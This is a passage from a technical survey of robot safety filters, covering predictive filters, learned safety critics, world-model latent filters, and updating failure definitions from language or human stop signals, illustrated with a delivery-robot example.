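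In simulations of chains of masses connected by springs of unknown stiffness, learning the stiffness enlarged this region by 21 per cent for three masses and 100 per cent for eight. The gains were 28 and 120 per cent when the terminal set also grew from past plans.

Statistical estimates do not always shrink in this way, because a confidence interval can shift as data arrive. Didier and colleagues suggest adopting a new interval only if it lies inside the old one. This protects the proof, but the filter then ignores evidence that the floor has become more slippery than any earlier interval allowed. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the region where the model is reliable grows with every round of training and that its noise estimates only improve, but retraining a neural network does not ensure either.

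Even without an update, the filter can be left with no plan if the robot's motion differs from the prediction by more than the allowance. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small deviations can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem that penalises violations of the limits instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. Its plans steer the robot back to states where the original problem can be solved, although the robot may break a limit on the way.

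### Preparing the terminal set

A wheeled robot indoors can easily use standing still as its terminal set, but this would work poorly for a racing car with a short planning horizon. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) therefore built a better terminal set for a real 1:28-scale car on a track 0.80 metres wide. The filter planned 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead and solved a new planning problem 80 times a second.

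Tearle and colleagues used a terminal set of states in which the car drives forwards near the centre line. They computed it offline with a simplified model at 21 different track curvatures, and found one controller and one set that worked for all of them. They then ran an optimiser from 1,000 random starting points to look for a state from which the full model would leave the set, and found none. The guarantee covers stretches of constant curvature but not the points where one stretch meets the next, which they judged adequate in practice. They also softened the track limits and the terminal constraint so that the optimisation problem always had a solution.

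When a human driver deliberately swerved towards the wall, the filter kept the car on the track. In a second experiment, a neural network learned to race on the real car by imitating an expert controller. In the first round, the filter repeatedly had to correct the network's attempts to cut corners. By the fifth round, it made almost no major interventions. The network improved from data throughout, but the filter's model and terminal set stayed the same.

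The terminal set can also grow during operation. If a past plan led safely from some state to the terminal set, that state is safe too and the software can add it. The 2018 linear filter and the methods of Didier and colleagues and Frauenknecht and colleagues all use versions of this idea. A larger terminal set makes a short horizon less restrictive, but it is again a stored safe set, and it is only as reliable as the model behind the old plans. For example, on a dry floor the robot might add the state of driving at 2 m/s when 0.85 metres from the wall. That state is no longer safe once someone mops the floor, though standing still clear of the wall remains safe.

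Backup policies are also usually prepared offline. Curi and colleagues train theirs in advance against every model that the existing data leave plausible. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set*, train a backup network against a second network that chooses the worst disturbances. The filter then verifies the backup network's proposed trajectory with a convex optimisation, which takes much less computation than searching for a robust plan from scratch. Their method still requires the terminal set and the disturbance bound to be supplied. Most of these methods also fix the bound on model error in advance, and learning it from data raises further statistical questions.

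### Planning for a walking robot

A terminal set is very hard to find for a walking robot. Shirwatkar and colleagues did not use one for a four-legged Unitree Go2. Their filter changes the robot's planned footsteps and leaves the motor commands to a walking policy that no longer learns. If a simulation predicts a collision, the filter tries 512 sequences of five footsteps in a full physics simulator and repeats the search three times, moving towards the better sequences. A value function trained offline estimates what happens after the fifth step.

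In simulated clutter, the filter reduced contact with obstacles to about 30 time steps on average. A barrier-function filter and a Hamilton–Jacobi filter, which both approximated the robot as a unicycle, allowed more contact and changed the intended footsteps more. Shirwatkar and colleagues also ran their filter on the real robot among obstacles. The filter does not guarantee safety, because it only penalizes collisions and the value function does not certify that the robot can stay safe. It also requires the shape and position of every obstacle beforehand.

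*SAFTER* (October 2026) keeps a prescribed backup strategy and checks whether it can recover the robot within a finite horizon. The tests used fixed policies in environments they had not trained in, with 500 episodes in each simulated environment and 30 trials on each real map. The policies navigated well, and in simulation they also performed well with the filter switched off. But the quadrotor policies that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained with a weak penalty came to depend on their filter.

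### The cost of planning and of looking up

The table compares the computing time for one plan. The figures for the two real robots are the intervals between plans, so they are upper limits on the computing time. The figure for the quadrotor is the time the filter added to each training step.

| Filter | Robot or system | State variables | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didier and colleagues | Three masses, simulated | 6 | 6 ms |
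| Didier and colleagues | Eight masses, simulated | 16 | 340 ms |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Quadrotor, simulated | 12 | 9 to 12 ms |
| Tearle and colleagues | Miniature car, real | 6 | 12.5 ms |
| Shirwatkar and colleagues | Four-legged robot, real | full physics model | about 330 ms |

With eight masses, the filter took 340 milliseconds, longer than the 200 milliseconds between control steps in that simulation, so a real machine could not have used it at that rate. The walking robot copes with slow planning because its policy keeps running at 50 Hz while the optimiser works, but it may then be following a plan based on old information. If the delivery robot planned at the optimiser's rate while moving at 2 m/s, it would travel about 0.66 metres between plans.

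Looking up a stored safe set takes far less computation while the robot is running. In *DualGuard MPPI* (2025), the controller of a real miniature car generated 1,000 possible trajectories of 100 steps each, 50 times a second, and used a stored reachability solution to filter them. The whole calculation, with up to 100,000 filtered steps, took well under 20 milliseconds. But the stored solution has to be computed before deployment, which becomes much harder as state variables are added. Going from 6 to 16 state variables made planning about 57 times slower for Didier and colleagues, whereas a grid with 31 points per axis would grow by a factor of about 800 trillion.

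Some researchers train a network to imitate the planner, to try to make it as fast as a lookup. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) stores the result of a planning problem in a neural network. In a test with two poorly fitted networks, the corrections inside the safe set were between 1.35 and 9.3 times as large as those of the exact filter. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the optimisation with a fixed sequence of solver steps, whose parameters it learns by trial and error. This takes much less computing per step than an ordinary predictive filter and needs no explicit model. But without a model in the filter, engineers can't enter a new disturbance bound when the floor changes and would have to retrain the filter.

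## Learning the safety filter together with the policy

The data that improve a robot's policy can also retrain its safety filter. Engineers then don't need an exact model or a precomputed table, but the filter becomes a learned component that can be wrong. Shih, Meier and Rai (2020) partly took this approach in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*. They trained a safety policy in simulation before deployment, then used the robot's measurements to update the safe set.

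### A safety policy learned in simulation

The unknown in their work is a physical parameter, such as the mass at the end of a robot arm. They use reinforcement learning to train a policy solely to avoid the failure set. The policy takes the state and a value for the parameter as inputs. During training, that value differs slightly from the simulator's true one, so the policy learns to tolerate small errors.

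In operation, the software keeps a best estimate of the parameter and a range that should contain the true value with a probability of about 95 per cent. The range is wide at first, which makes the safe set small. At every control step, the software does the following:

1. Simulate the safety policy from the current state for T steps, once for each of many parameter values in the range.
2. Take the smallest margin l that occurs in any of these simulations as the safety value.
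3. Apply the task's action if this value is at least a threshold ε, and the safety policy's action otherwise.
4. Compare the robot's actual motion with the prediction, and update the estimate and the range.

This resembles model predictive shielding, but with a learned backup policy and a range of models instead of one. For the delivery robot, the safety policy would be full braking. If D could be anything from 0 to 1.5, the longest simulated stopping distance from 2 m/s would be 0.80 metres. Once measurements narrowed the range to between 0.2 and 0.4, that distance would fall to 0.56 metres, so the safe set would grow.

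Shih and colleagues prove that the safety value never exceeds the best margin that any policy could achieve over the same T steps. This holds because the simulated safety policy can at most equal the best policy, and the software uses the worst result over the parameter range. The proof requires the range to be a finite list that includes the true parameter. A mass can take any value, so they simulated closely spaced values, and they acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee. The software also checks the state before the task's action, so ε must be large enough to cover one step of arbitrary motion.

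All the tests were in simulation. In the harder ones, each robot started close to an obstacle, and its true mass was up to 30 per cent lower than assumed. The arms took random actions whenever the filter allowed, and the quadrotor pushed itself down towards the obstacle. The table shows the share of 200 trials without a collision.

| Simulated robot | State variables | Fixed estimate | Updated estimate |
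|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with two links | 4 | 85% | 99.5% |
| Arm with three links | 6 | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| Arm with three links and damped joints | 6 | 64.5% | 87% |
| Quadrotor | 8 | 85% | 95% |

Updating the estimate helped in every case, but the undamped three-link arm still hit the obstacle in most trials. The collision rate fell sharply with damping, which, according to Shih and colleagues, made a good safety policy easier to learn. The three-link filter's main weakness was therefore probably the safety policy itself, which does not change after deployment.

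Updates also reduced excess caution. A simulated car that kept its wide initial range of possible speeds avoided an obstacle but turned away so early that it missed its goal. The car reached the goal when it updated that range.

In another test, a two-link arm learned its dynamics while planning short movements towards a goal. When every planned state had to pass the safety check, the arm collided in 4 of 100 runs, compared with 21 without the check. It also reached the goal in 93 runs instead of 77. Each check took 0.17 seconds on average, longer than the simulation's 0.1-second steps, so a real arm would need faster code or a slower control rate.

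### Dyna-SAuR: learning the model, the filter and the policy in turn

Engineers using the method of Shih and colleagues still have to supply the equations of motion and name the unknown parameter. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, removed both requirements in April 2026. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, starts from a definition of failure and some initial data, and repeats this loop:

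1. Train seven neural networks on all the data so far. Each one predicts the next state from the current state and action, along with the spread of random variation.
2. Measure how much the networks disagree. A combination of state and action counts as certain if the uncertainty this causes is below a threshold.
3. Train a new filter inside the learned model to keep the simulated robot out of both the failure set and the uncertain region.
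4. Test the filter in the model, and continue training until the simulated runs stop getting longer.
5. Train a new policy behind this filter, partly in the model and partly on the robot, and record what the robot actually does.
6. Add these records to the data and start again.

The robot can make mistakes in the model without doing damage, but only where the model is reliable. New data reduce the disagreement between the networks, so the reliable region grows and the next filter can allow more actions.

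At each state, the filter divides the possible actions into an allowed part and a forbidden part, and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. A neural network chooses the dividing line by producing a vector u with a length between 0 and 1. An action a is allowed if

w · a ≥ b, where w = u / ‖u‖ and b = (2‖u‖ − 1) ‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's components. The direction of u determines which side of the line is allowed, and the length of u determines how much the filter forbids. For a cart with a single motor whose force ranges from −1 to 1, u = 0.25 allows every force above −0.5, while u = 0.9 allows only forces above 0.8. When Eisele and colleagues had the network output w and b directly, it failed to learn a reliable filter.

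During training, the filter earns 1 point for every step the simulated robot stays both safe and certain. When the robot leaves that region, the filter loses 1/(1 − γ) points and the run ends. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, the loss is 100 points, and a run that lasts T steps has a total score of

(1 − 2γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

The score is zero for a run of about 69 steps and approaches 100 for very long runs. The expected score at a state therefore gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure. A further penalty on the length of u discourages the filter from forbidding more than necessary.

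The goal behind this score is to keep the robot safe with a given probability over a finite horizon. Eisele and colleagues call a state viable if some policy can keep the robot safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. Like Curi and colleagues, they make no claim about unlimited time. Inside the model, the robot must also stay in the certain region. However, there is no proof that the trained filter reaches this probability. Training ends when the simulated runs stop getting longer, whatever their length, so the evidence for safety is the number of failures in the experiments.

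### How often Dyna-SAuR still failed

Both test robots were simulated. In CartPole, a cart with an upright pole had to drive to a goal near the end of its track without running off the track or letting the pole tip more than 24 degrees. In Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables had to walk as fast as possible without falling, jumping too high or leaning too far.

Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with three other methods over ten training runs per task. PPO-Lagrangian penalises failures to make them rare on average. DH-RL learns a filter similar to Dyna-SAuR's, but by trial and error in a simulator. Infoprop-Dyna learns a model the same way as Dyna-SAuR but does not account for safety.

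On CartPole, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per training run and earned more reward than the other two safe methods. On Walker, it earned about as much as PPO-Lagrangian. On both tasks, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than any other method. Infoprop-Dyna earned the most reward on both, so Dyna-SAuR still gave up some reward for safety. Because the Walker comparison is a ratio, Dyna-SAuR may still have fallen many times. If another method fell 10,000 times, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100 falls.

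These counts also leave out the initial data. CartPole needed 30,000 steps. Walker needed 4 million, because the networks must be trained on many combinations of its six motor commands before their outputs agree. A stabilising controller produced these data without a safety filter, and random actions replaced its commands at every second step. At 50 steps a second, 4 million steps would take a real robot about 22 hours. Eisele and colleagues note that logged data from any other controller would also work. A simulator could supply some of the data too, but then the model would start with the simulator's errors.

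The certain region was a cautious estimate of where the CartPole model was accurate. Eisele and colleagues compared five successive models' predictions with the simulator's true next states on two slices through the state space. Every prediction inside the certain region had an error below 0.01, and the model was also accurate well outside it. The region expanded far enough for the cart to reach a goal far from the initial data. On Walker, the region grew less and performance levelled off, although the robot learned a walking gait absent from its initial data. The researchers list exploration with many state variables as a limitation.

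Disagreement between networks shows a lack of data, but it may not show that the environment has changed. Suppose the delivery robot has stopped thousands of times on a dry floor, and then someone mops it. The robot's position and speed are as familiar as before, so all seven networks still predict nearly the same dry-floor deceleration. The filter therefore doesn't intervene any earlier, and the robot hits the wall. Measurements from the wet floor would correct the model only in the next round, and training one filter took about 40 minutes for CartPole and 7 hours for Walker.

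### Safety critics trained beside the policy

Other methods skip the model and train a safety critic directly on the robot's experience. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), the critic is pre-trained together with a first policy and learns to estimate the probability of future failure for each state and action. The policy then adapts to its final task, with the critic restricting what it tries.

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a critic to judge safety cautiously while the robot explores. They prove an upper bound on the likelihood of a catastrophic failure at every training iteration, and show that their method eventually learns as fast as ordinary reinforcement learning. The bound gives some assurance during learning, when the robot is most likely to crash, but it allows occasional failures. If the bound were 1 per cent per run,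 a thousand runs could include about ten crashes.

Sue and colleagues give a stronger proof with a more demanding condition. They train the task policy and the safety critic at the same time, on the same experience but with separate records and rewards. The safety reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and is higher further from the failure set. With a fixed penalty for failure, discounting could again make a doomed state look safe. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 that comes 200 steps later counts for only 13 now, while the robot could earn up to 87 on the way. They therefore set the penalty for a failure at time t to

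1 / (γᵗ (1 − γ))

Discounting cancels the factor γᵗ, so a failure at any time lowers the return measured from the start of the episode by 100, which is more than the reward the robot can collect before failing. Sue and colleagues prove that a filter using the optimal critic keeps a safe robot safe at every step. The guarantee no longer holds if training falls short of the optimum, as it normally does.

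With a threshold that Sue and colleagues chose by experiment, the filter kept a simulated car safe in every test episode when applied to the policy trained alongside it, to random actions, and to two separately trained policies. With a third separately trained policy, the car broke a limit in 1.2 per cent of episodes. They attribute this to randomness in the policy and the filter.

The filter was also tested on a soft silicone limb that bends when electric current heats its metal coils. The limb had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical, and the simulator used to train the filter had a typical error of 15 degrees. The filter kept the limb within its limits, but only after the threshold was raised from 0 to 90, which made the filter very cautious.

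A more recent method, *FAITH* (2026), trains a critic, a backup policy and a filter while the task policy learns. The task policy's reward contains no safety term, but the policy still learns to work with the filter because the filter affects outcomes, and so the reward the policy receives.

### Reachability values in online learning

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) uses a safety critic to shape the policy during training. The critic learns reachability values online from recorded experience, using a discounted target common to many safety critics. Training moves the policy towards safe actions with more reward when the critic classifies the state as safe, and towards actions that reduce the worst future violation when it classifies the state as unsafe.

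The policy is a diffusion model, which starts from a random action and refines it in several steps. Diffusion models help when the safe actions fall into separate groups. If a drone can safely pass a pillar on the left or the right, a diffusion model can learn both routes instead of averaging them into a path that hits the pillar.

The safety analysis assumes that the critic's error never exceeds some ε wherever the method uses it. Tightening the threshold by ε would then prevent the method from classifying any unsafe state as safe. Li, Kim and Herbert do not establish such an ε and use no safety margin in their experiments, so the evidence for safety is the observed rate of violations and misclassifications. They describe learning an accurate reachability critic from continually changing data as an open challenge.

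On simulated tasks with a nine-variable quadrotor and a 16-variable fighter aircraft, their method had the lowest share of states labelled safe that led to a violation. On a simpler drone task that kept the drone close to its limits, an older reachability method did better.

Two further tasks imposed a speed limit on simulated animals, a swimmer and a running cheetah. After training, the swimmer exceeded the limit for an average of 0.5 steps per episode and the cheetah for almost none. The lowest averages among the other methods were 6.5 steps for the swimmer and 8.4 for the cheetah. However, violations peaked during the first tenth of training, which a robot learning on real hardware would also have to go through.

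The cheetah task also shows how badly online learning of reachability values can fail. Li, Kim and Herbert trained an older reachability method on it five times with different random seeds. In two of the five runs, the final policy broke the speed limit at almost every step.

### Errors on newly visited states

A critic learns about danger from the failures in its data, and training carries that information back to the states that led to them, as the grid sweeps do. Unlike a grid, which covers every state, the robot's records cover only the places and speeds it has tried, so the critic's output anywhere else is an extrapolation.

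Suppose the delivery robot has so far driven at up to 1 m/s, and its critic has learned from a few collisions that the robot needs 0.05 metres to stop from 0.5 m/s and 0.20 metres from 1 m/s. The policy then learns to drive at 2 m/s to deliver faster. If the critic extends the straight line through those two points, it predicts a stopping distance of 0.50 metres. The true distance is 0.80 metres, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The filter brakes 0.50 metres from the wall, and the robot hits it at about 1.2 m/s.

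The critic was accurate on all its data, so a test on those data would not have revealed the problem. Eisele and colleagues point out that this kind of training reduces the average error over the data, so the estimates are generally best where data are plentiful. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) warns that data from a single policy may cover only a narrow region, and recommends learning about safety from everything the robot has experienced.

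A filter that works well makes the shortage worse because it prevents the failures the critic would learn from. It also keeps the robot away from states the critic wrongly classifies as unsafe, so the robot never collects the data that would correct those errors. If the critic wrongly classifies a state as safe, the robot may go there, and the correction may come from a crash.

*Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) reports tests in which a filter that did not match the current policy was worse than no filter. On a transport task, 57.8 per cent of runs were safe without a filter, 18.2 per cent with a filter trained offline, and 80.2 per cent with one that adapted online. On a second task, the offline filter reduced the share of safe runs from 45.5 to 27.3 per cent. A perfect filter would not have needed to adapt to the policy,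 but these offline filters evidently made serious errors in the situations the policies produced.

FAITH takes the simple precaution of keeping earlier unsafe and nearly unsafe experiences in its data, so that the critic does not lose what it learned from them when the policy changes. This would not help the delivery robot at 2 m/s, because it has never moved that fast and has no experience at that speed to keep.

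Dyna-SAuR can simulate new failures in its model. Many of its simulated runs start shortly before the point where an earlier run failed, when the robot may still be able to recover. Half of the runs use the latest policy with added noise, and the other half use random actions, so the filter also has to handle actions the current policy would be unlikely to take. When Eisele and colleagues removed the starting points near earlier failures, the number of real failures rose.

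Avoiding uncertain regions helps more directly with the speed problem. If the networks' predictions differ above 1 m/s, the filter holds the robot near that speed. Data from just below the limit can then make the model reliable slightly above it, so the next filter can allow a slightly higher speed. This fails if all seven networks extend the same straight line, because their wrong predictions would agree and the filter would not treat them as uncertain.

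A critic can also depend too heavily on the conditions in which it was trained. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares two types of critic. One evaluates only the state, so it relies on a nominal model to predict what an action will do. The other evaluates the state and action together, and it held up better on uneven ground with stronger pushes.

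If the robot reaches unfamiliar states anyway, it can stop. The system in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) halts when its filter cannot find an action that keeps the uncertainty below a threshold. Halting is reasonable for an arm stacking blocks, but a drone cannot just switch off its motors, and the delivery robot at 2 m/s still needs 0.80 metres to stop.

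## Changing what counts as a failure after deployment

A safety critic learns from failures, but somebody must first decide which events count as failures. Suppose an expensive rug begins 3 metres in front of the wall, and nobody told the delivery robot to avoid it. At 2 m/s and 0.80 metres from the rug, the robot must brake at once to stay off it. The filter computes a margin of 3.0 metres, because l measures only the distance to the wall. As with the spilled soup, better data about the brakes and the floor would not help. Crossing the rug repeatedly would not help either, because the robot's records don't show that anyone objects.

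A coffee spill involves both kinds of ignorance. The robot can measure how slippery the floor has become, but somebody has to tell it that the owner doesn't want coffee tracked through the house.

A new kind of failure can change the old safety margins too. If the robot must slow at 1.6 m/s² or less to keep soup in its bowl, it needs at least 1.25 metres to stop from 2 m/s, not 0.80. At that speed and 1 metre from the wall, it can avoid a collision or a spill, but not both. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this effect on a robot arm carrying water. The arm first stopped in 0.73 seconds, which tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller took the liquid into account, the arm stopped in 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees.

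### Turning an instruction into a region to avoid

The simplest way to correct an incomplete failure set is to tell the robot what is missing. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets people do this while the robot is driving.

1. Start with a map of the walls and furniture, and compute V from it.
2. When a person gives an instruction, such as to avoid the area inside some caution tape, pass it to a vision-language model along with the current camera image. This model finds objects that match a description and draws a box around each.
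3. Use the depth camera to project the boxes onto the floor.
4. Add the resulting area to the failure set.
5. Recompute V with a warm start from the old V, and load the result into the filter.

Because the failure set has grown, the old V is too high until the sweeps finish. In one simulation, the update took 3 seconds. The delivery robot would travel 6 metres in that time at 2 m/s, so it would need to receive the instruction at least 6.8 metres before the rug, unless it slowed down while waiting.

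Santos and colleagues tested the system in two simulated homes, one with a workout area and one with a rug in the hallway. Ordinary mapping software does not recognise a mat or a rug as an obstacle. The researchers compared planners with and without the instruction, and with and without a filter. Only the robot with both stayed out of the forbidden areas. The robot with only the instruction collided in the first home and drove over the rug in the second.

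In the home with the workout area, the researchers gave the instruction after 6, 9 or 12 seconds, and the timing mattered as expected. At 12 seconds, it was too late for the robot to stay out of the area completely, and the filter could only steer it out as quickly as possible.

On a real wheeled robot, the system kept out of a taped-off area and reached the goal in 26.2 seconds. A planner with no information about the tape drove the robot through the area and took 17.6 seconds. Santos and colleagues report whether each controller obeyed the restrictions, but give no failure rate over repeated runs.

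The wording of an instruction also affected the size of the forbidden region. When the researchers described the workout area as "floormat and weights", the region was 0.83 times the true size. When they called it an "exercise station", it was about four times too large and covered most of the room.

*From Words to Safety* (2025) uses a language model to turn instructions into structured rules, and combines it with a three-dimensional map of objects and a predictive safety filter. This type of filter can account for a new region in its next plan without recomputing V.

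Some harms cannot be specified as a region for the robot to avoid. Tsai and colleagues imagine a household robot that has to move a lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. Even if the robot keeps its arm well away from the pitcher, moving the lamp can pull the pitcher off the table. To prevent this, the filter has to predict how moving the lamp will affect the pitcher.

### Latent safety filters

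*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter for failures that are easy to see but hard to write as equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag. The filter uses a world model, a neural network trained on recordings of camera images and robot actions. The network compresses the images into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state z′ for any action u.

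A separate network, the failure classifier, learns from labelled images. Its output ℓ(z) is negative when the image shows a failure, so it can replace the distance l in the reachability calculation:

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over u of the expected value of V(z′) }

The latent state had 544 numbers in one version, far too many for a grid, so Nakamura and colleagues trained V by reinforcement learning inside the world model, with the same kind of discounted target as other safety critics. The filter predicts the result of each proposed action and replaces the action if V(z′) is too low. Unlike the original game, the formula averages over possible next states, so it does not protect against a worst-case disturbance.

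V can detect a coming failure before it is visible. In simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one unsafe run, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car for which a grid solver gives the exact safe set. Starting from 250 recoverable states, the latent safety policy avoided the obstacle in 96 per cent of cases. A comparison policy given the car's true position and heading avoided it in 98.4 per cent. On the block task, a red block fell in 20 per cent of runs with the filter, compared with 36 per cent without it. The filter also raised the share of runs that succeeded safely from 64 to 80 per cent.

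In the physical test, a robot arm lifted an open bag of Skittles. The researchers deliberately trained one policy on unsafe ways of lifting the bag. That policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. A second policy, trained on safe demonstrations, spilled one sweet in 15 runs without the filter and one in 15 with it, so the filter did not interfere with it.

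The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model recognised the bags as similar but predicted their movement wrongly, an error that a correct definition of failure would not fix.

The world model also needed examples of failures to learn to predict them. In 150 of its 1,300 training recordings, the arm spilled sweets. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter has no formal guarantee and that each new constraint requires a new V.

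### Choosing the failure with a picture or a sentence

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, avoided this retraining by giving V the failure as an input, much like the parameter in a parameter-conditioned network. The user supplies a picture of the situation to avoid, and the world model turns it into a latent state z_c. A state z then counts as a failure if

similarity(z, z_c) ≥ s

where s is a threshold. During training, any image in the robot's recordings can serve as the forbidden picture. Comparing the raw latent states was often a poor guide to what people considered similar, so Agrawal and colleagues trained another network to emphasise the features relevant to failure.

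Tests of the method used a simulated car and a real arm that swept objects across a table. A user could forbid the arm from pushing objects into one region, then forbid a different region instead. The filter performed about as well as filters trained for a single constraint.

A written constraint is usually easier to provide than a picture. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained one safety critic to follow different written constraints. In CrossSafe, Tabbara and colleagues instead varied the robot's body and kept collision as the only failure. The language-conditioned critic takes its input from the vision-language part of the robot model π0.5, which combines camera images, the constraint and the robot's own state. One reason to use a separate filter is that current robot models may ignore safety instructions given to them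 directly.

The table shows results from 50 simulated scenes per task. One version of the filter received the exact positions of all objects, while the other received only camera images.

| | No filter | Filter, exact positions | Filter, camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place: hit a forbidden object | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Pick and place: completed the task | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: hit a forbidden object | 84% | 48% | 72% |
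| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Three blocks: grasped in the required order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Three blocks: completed the stack | 0% | 48% | 52% |

The unfiltered robot scored zero on the block task because the researchers always placed a wrong block closest to it. The filter clearly followed the instructions on that task. On the wiping task, the camera-based filter prevented almost all useful work, yet the robot still hit a forbidden object in 72 per cent of scenes.

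To check that the filter was not just avoiding every object, the researchers steered the robot towards a forbidden object in one run and a permitted object in another. On the pick-and-place task, the robot touched the forbidden object in 26 per cent of scenes and the permitted one in 74 per cent. With objects the filter had not seen in training, the figures were 52 and 60 per cent, so the filter barely distinguished forbidden objects from permitted ones.

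Training the critic also requires a way to judge whether a failure has occurred. Tabbara and colleagues used exact distances from the simulator because the eleven vision-language models they tested were not reliable enough. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95 per cent of harmless images but only 56 per cent of failures. Another detected 86 per cent of failures but mislabelled 64 per cent of harmless images. A sentence can therefore specify which object to avoid or grasp, but the filter cannot yet learn a new type of harm from the sentence alone.

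### Learning from a stop button

People can often recognise unsafe behaviour without being able to describe it in advance. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, asked only that a person watch a policy in operation and stop any run that looks unsafe. The last state of each stopped run becomes an error state. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate, then turns these states into a warning system:

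1. For each of the N error states, measure the distance to the nearest other error state.
2. Sort these distances from smallest to largest. Let k be (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and let r be the k-th distance.
3. Give a warning whenever the robot comes within r of any error state.

If a future run becomes unsafe, the probability of a warning is at least 1 − ε. With 25 error states and ε = 0.1, k is 24, and the system flags at least 90 per cent of unsafe runs on average. The proof relies on a future error from the same source being equally likely to hold any of the 26 places when all the errors are ranked by distance to their nearest neighbour. A 90 per cent guarantee requires at least nine error states.

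The guarantee does not mean that 90 per cent of all runs are safe or that 90 per cent of warnings are correct. The system could meet it by giving warnings almost everywhere. To reduce false alarms, Feldman and colleagues also use the distance to the nearest safe state, and doing so leaves the guarantee intact. The 90 per cent is an average over repeated data collection, so a system built from one set of 25 errors may do worse.

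A warning may also come too late, because one given at the moment the run becomes unsafe still counts under the guarantee. If a person stops the delivery robot only when it touches the rug, a warning at the edge of the rug satisfies the theorem. To get a useful warning at 2 m/s, the person would have to stop the robot at least 0.80 metres earlier, or mark an earlier state in the recording as unsafe.

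The theorem assumes that future errors come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The policy, the robot's dynamics, the starting conditions and the person's standards must therefore stay the same, or at least change in ways that do not affect where errors occur. Online reinforcement learning changes the policy by design. Feldman and colleagues bound the resulting loss of coverage by

N/(N + 1) × (2d − d²)

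where d measures the difference between the old and new error distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely separate. With 25 errors and d = 0.1, the guarantee drops from 90 to about 72 per cent.

Their simulations showed how a safety measure can cause such a change. A quadrotor flying among four obstacles that its planner did not know about crashed in 52 per cent of flights. When the researchers made the planner avoid the suspected unsafe region at all times, the quadrotor still crashed in 32 per cent, because errors then occurred at the corners of obstacles outside that region. Another method reduced crashes to 14 per cent by leaving the original policy in control until its planned path entered the region, then steering towards an earlier safe flight.

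For a test on a real quadrotor, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 of them, for example when the drone passed too close above a table or flew through a ladder. In 30 real flights with the modified policy, the drone generally flew higher over the table and avoided flying through the ladder.

Another person might have stopped different flights. Feldman and colleagues suggest checking whether the region learned from one person's signals covers the errors marked by another. If it does not, the robot can avoid both regions, which satisfies both people but leaves it less room to move.

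### Adding a restriction and lifting one

Santos and colleagues' update rule can only add areas to the failure set, so if somebody takes down the caution tape, the robot will keep avoiding the empty floor until someone resets its map.

It makes sense for restrictions to be easier to add than to remove, because keeping an unnecessary one usually forces the robot to take a detour, while dropping a necessary one may ruin the rug or injure someone. Recomputing the safe set is also less urgent after removing a restriction than after adding one, because the old set remains valid.

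Adding a restriction can still cause problems. A region four times too large may block every route to the goal. The robot may already be inside the new region, or too close to stop in time. A new restriction may also conflict with an old one. Suppose a person steps in front of the delivery robot, and the robot can avoid them only by crossing the rug. If l is the smaller of the distances to the person and the rug, the filter treats the two failures as equally serious. Tsai and colleagues argue that robots need explicit priorities, so that a robot carrying a drink, for example, first avoids a person and then tries to limit the spill.

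They propose that the robot store what each restriction applies to, the evidence for it, and the evidence required to lift it. In their example, a robot wipes up paint with a cloth and is interrupted while rinsing the cloth. Later, someone asks the robot to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so the robot cannot see whether any paint remains. Even if its task record lists the cloth as cleaned, the robot should inspect the cloth, finish washing it, or use another one. Similarly, a robot should not reopen a taped-off area just because its latest camera image doesn't show the tape, which may be hidden behind a chair.

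### Who may change the rule

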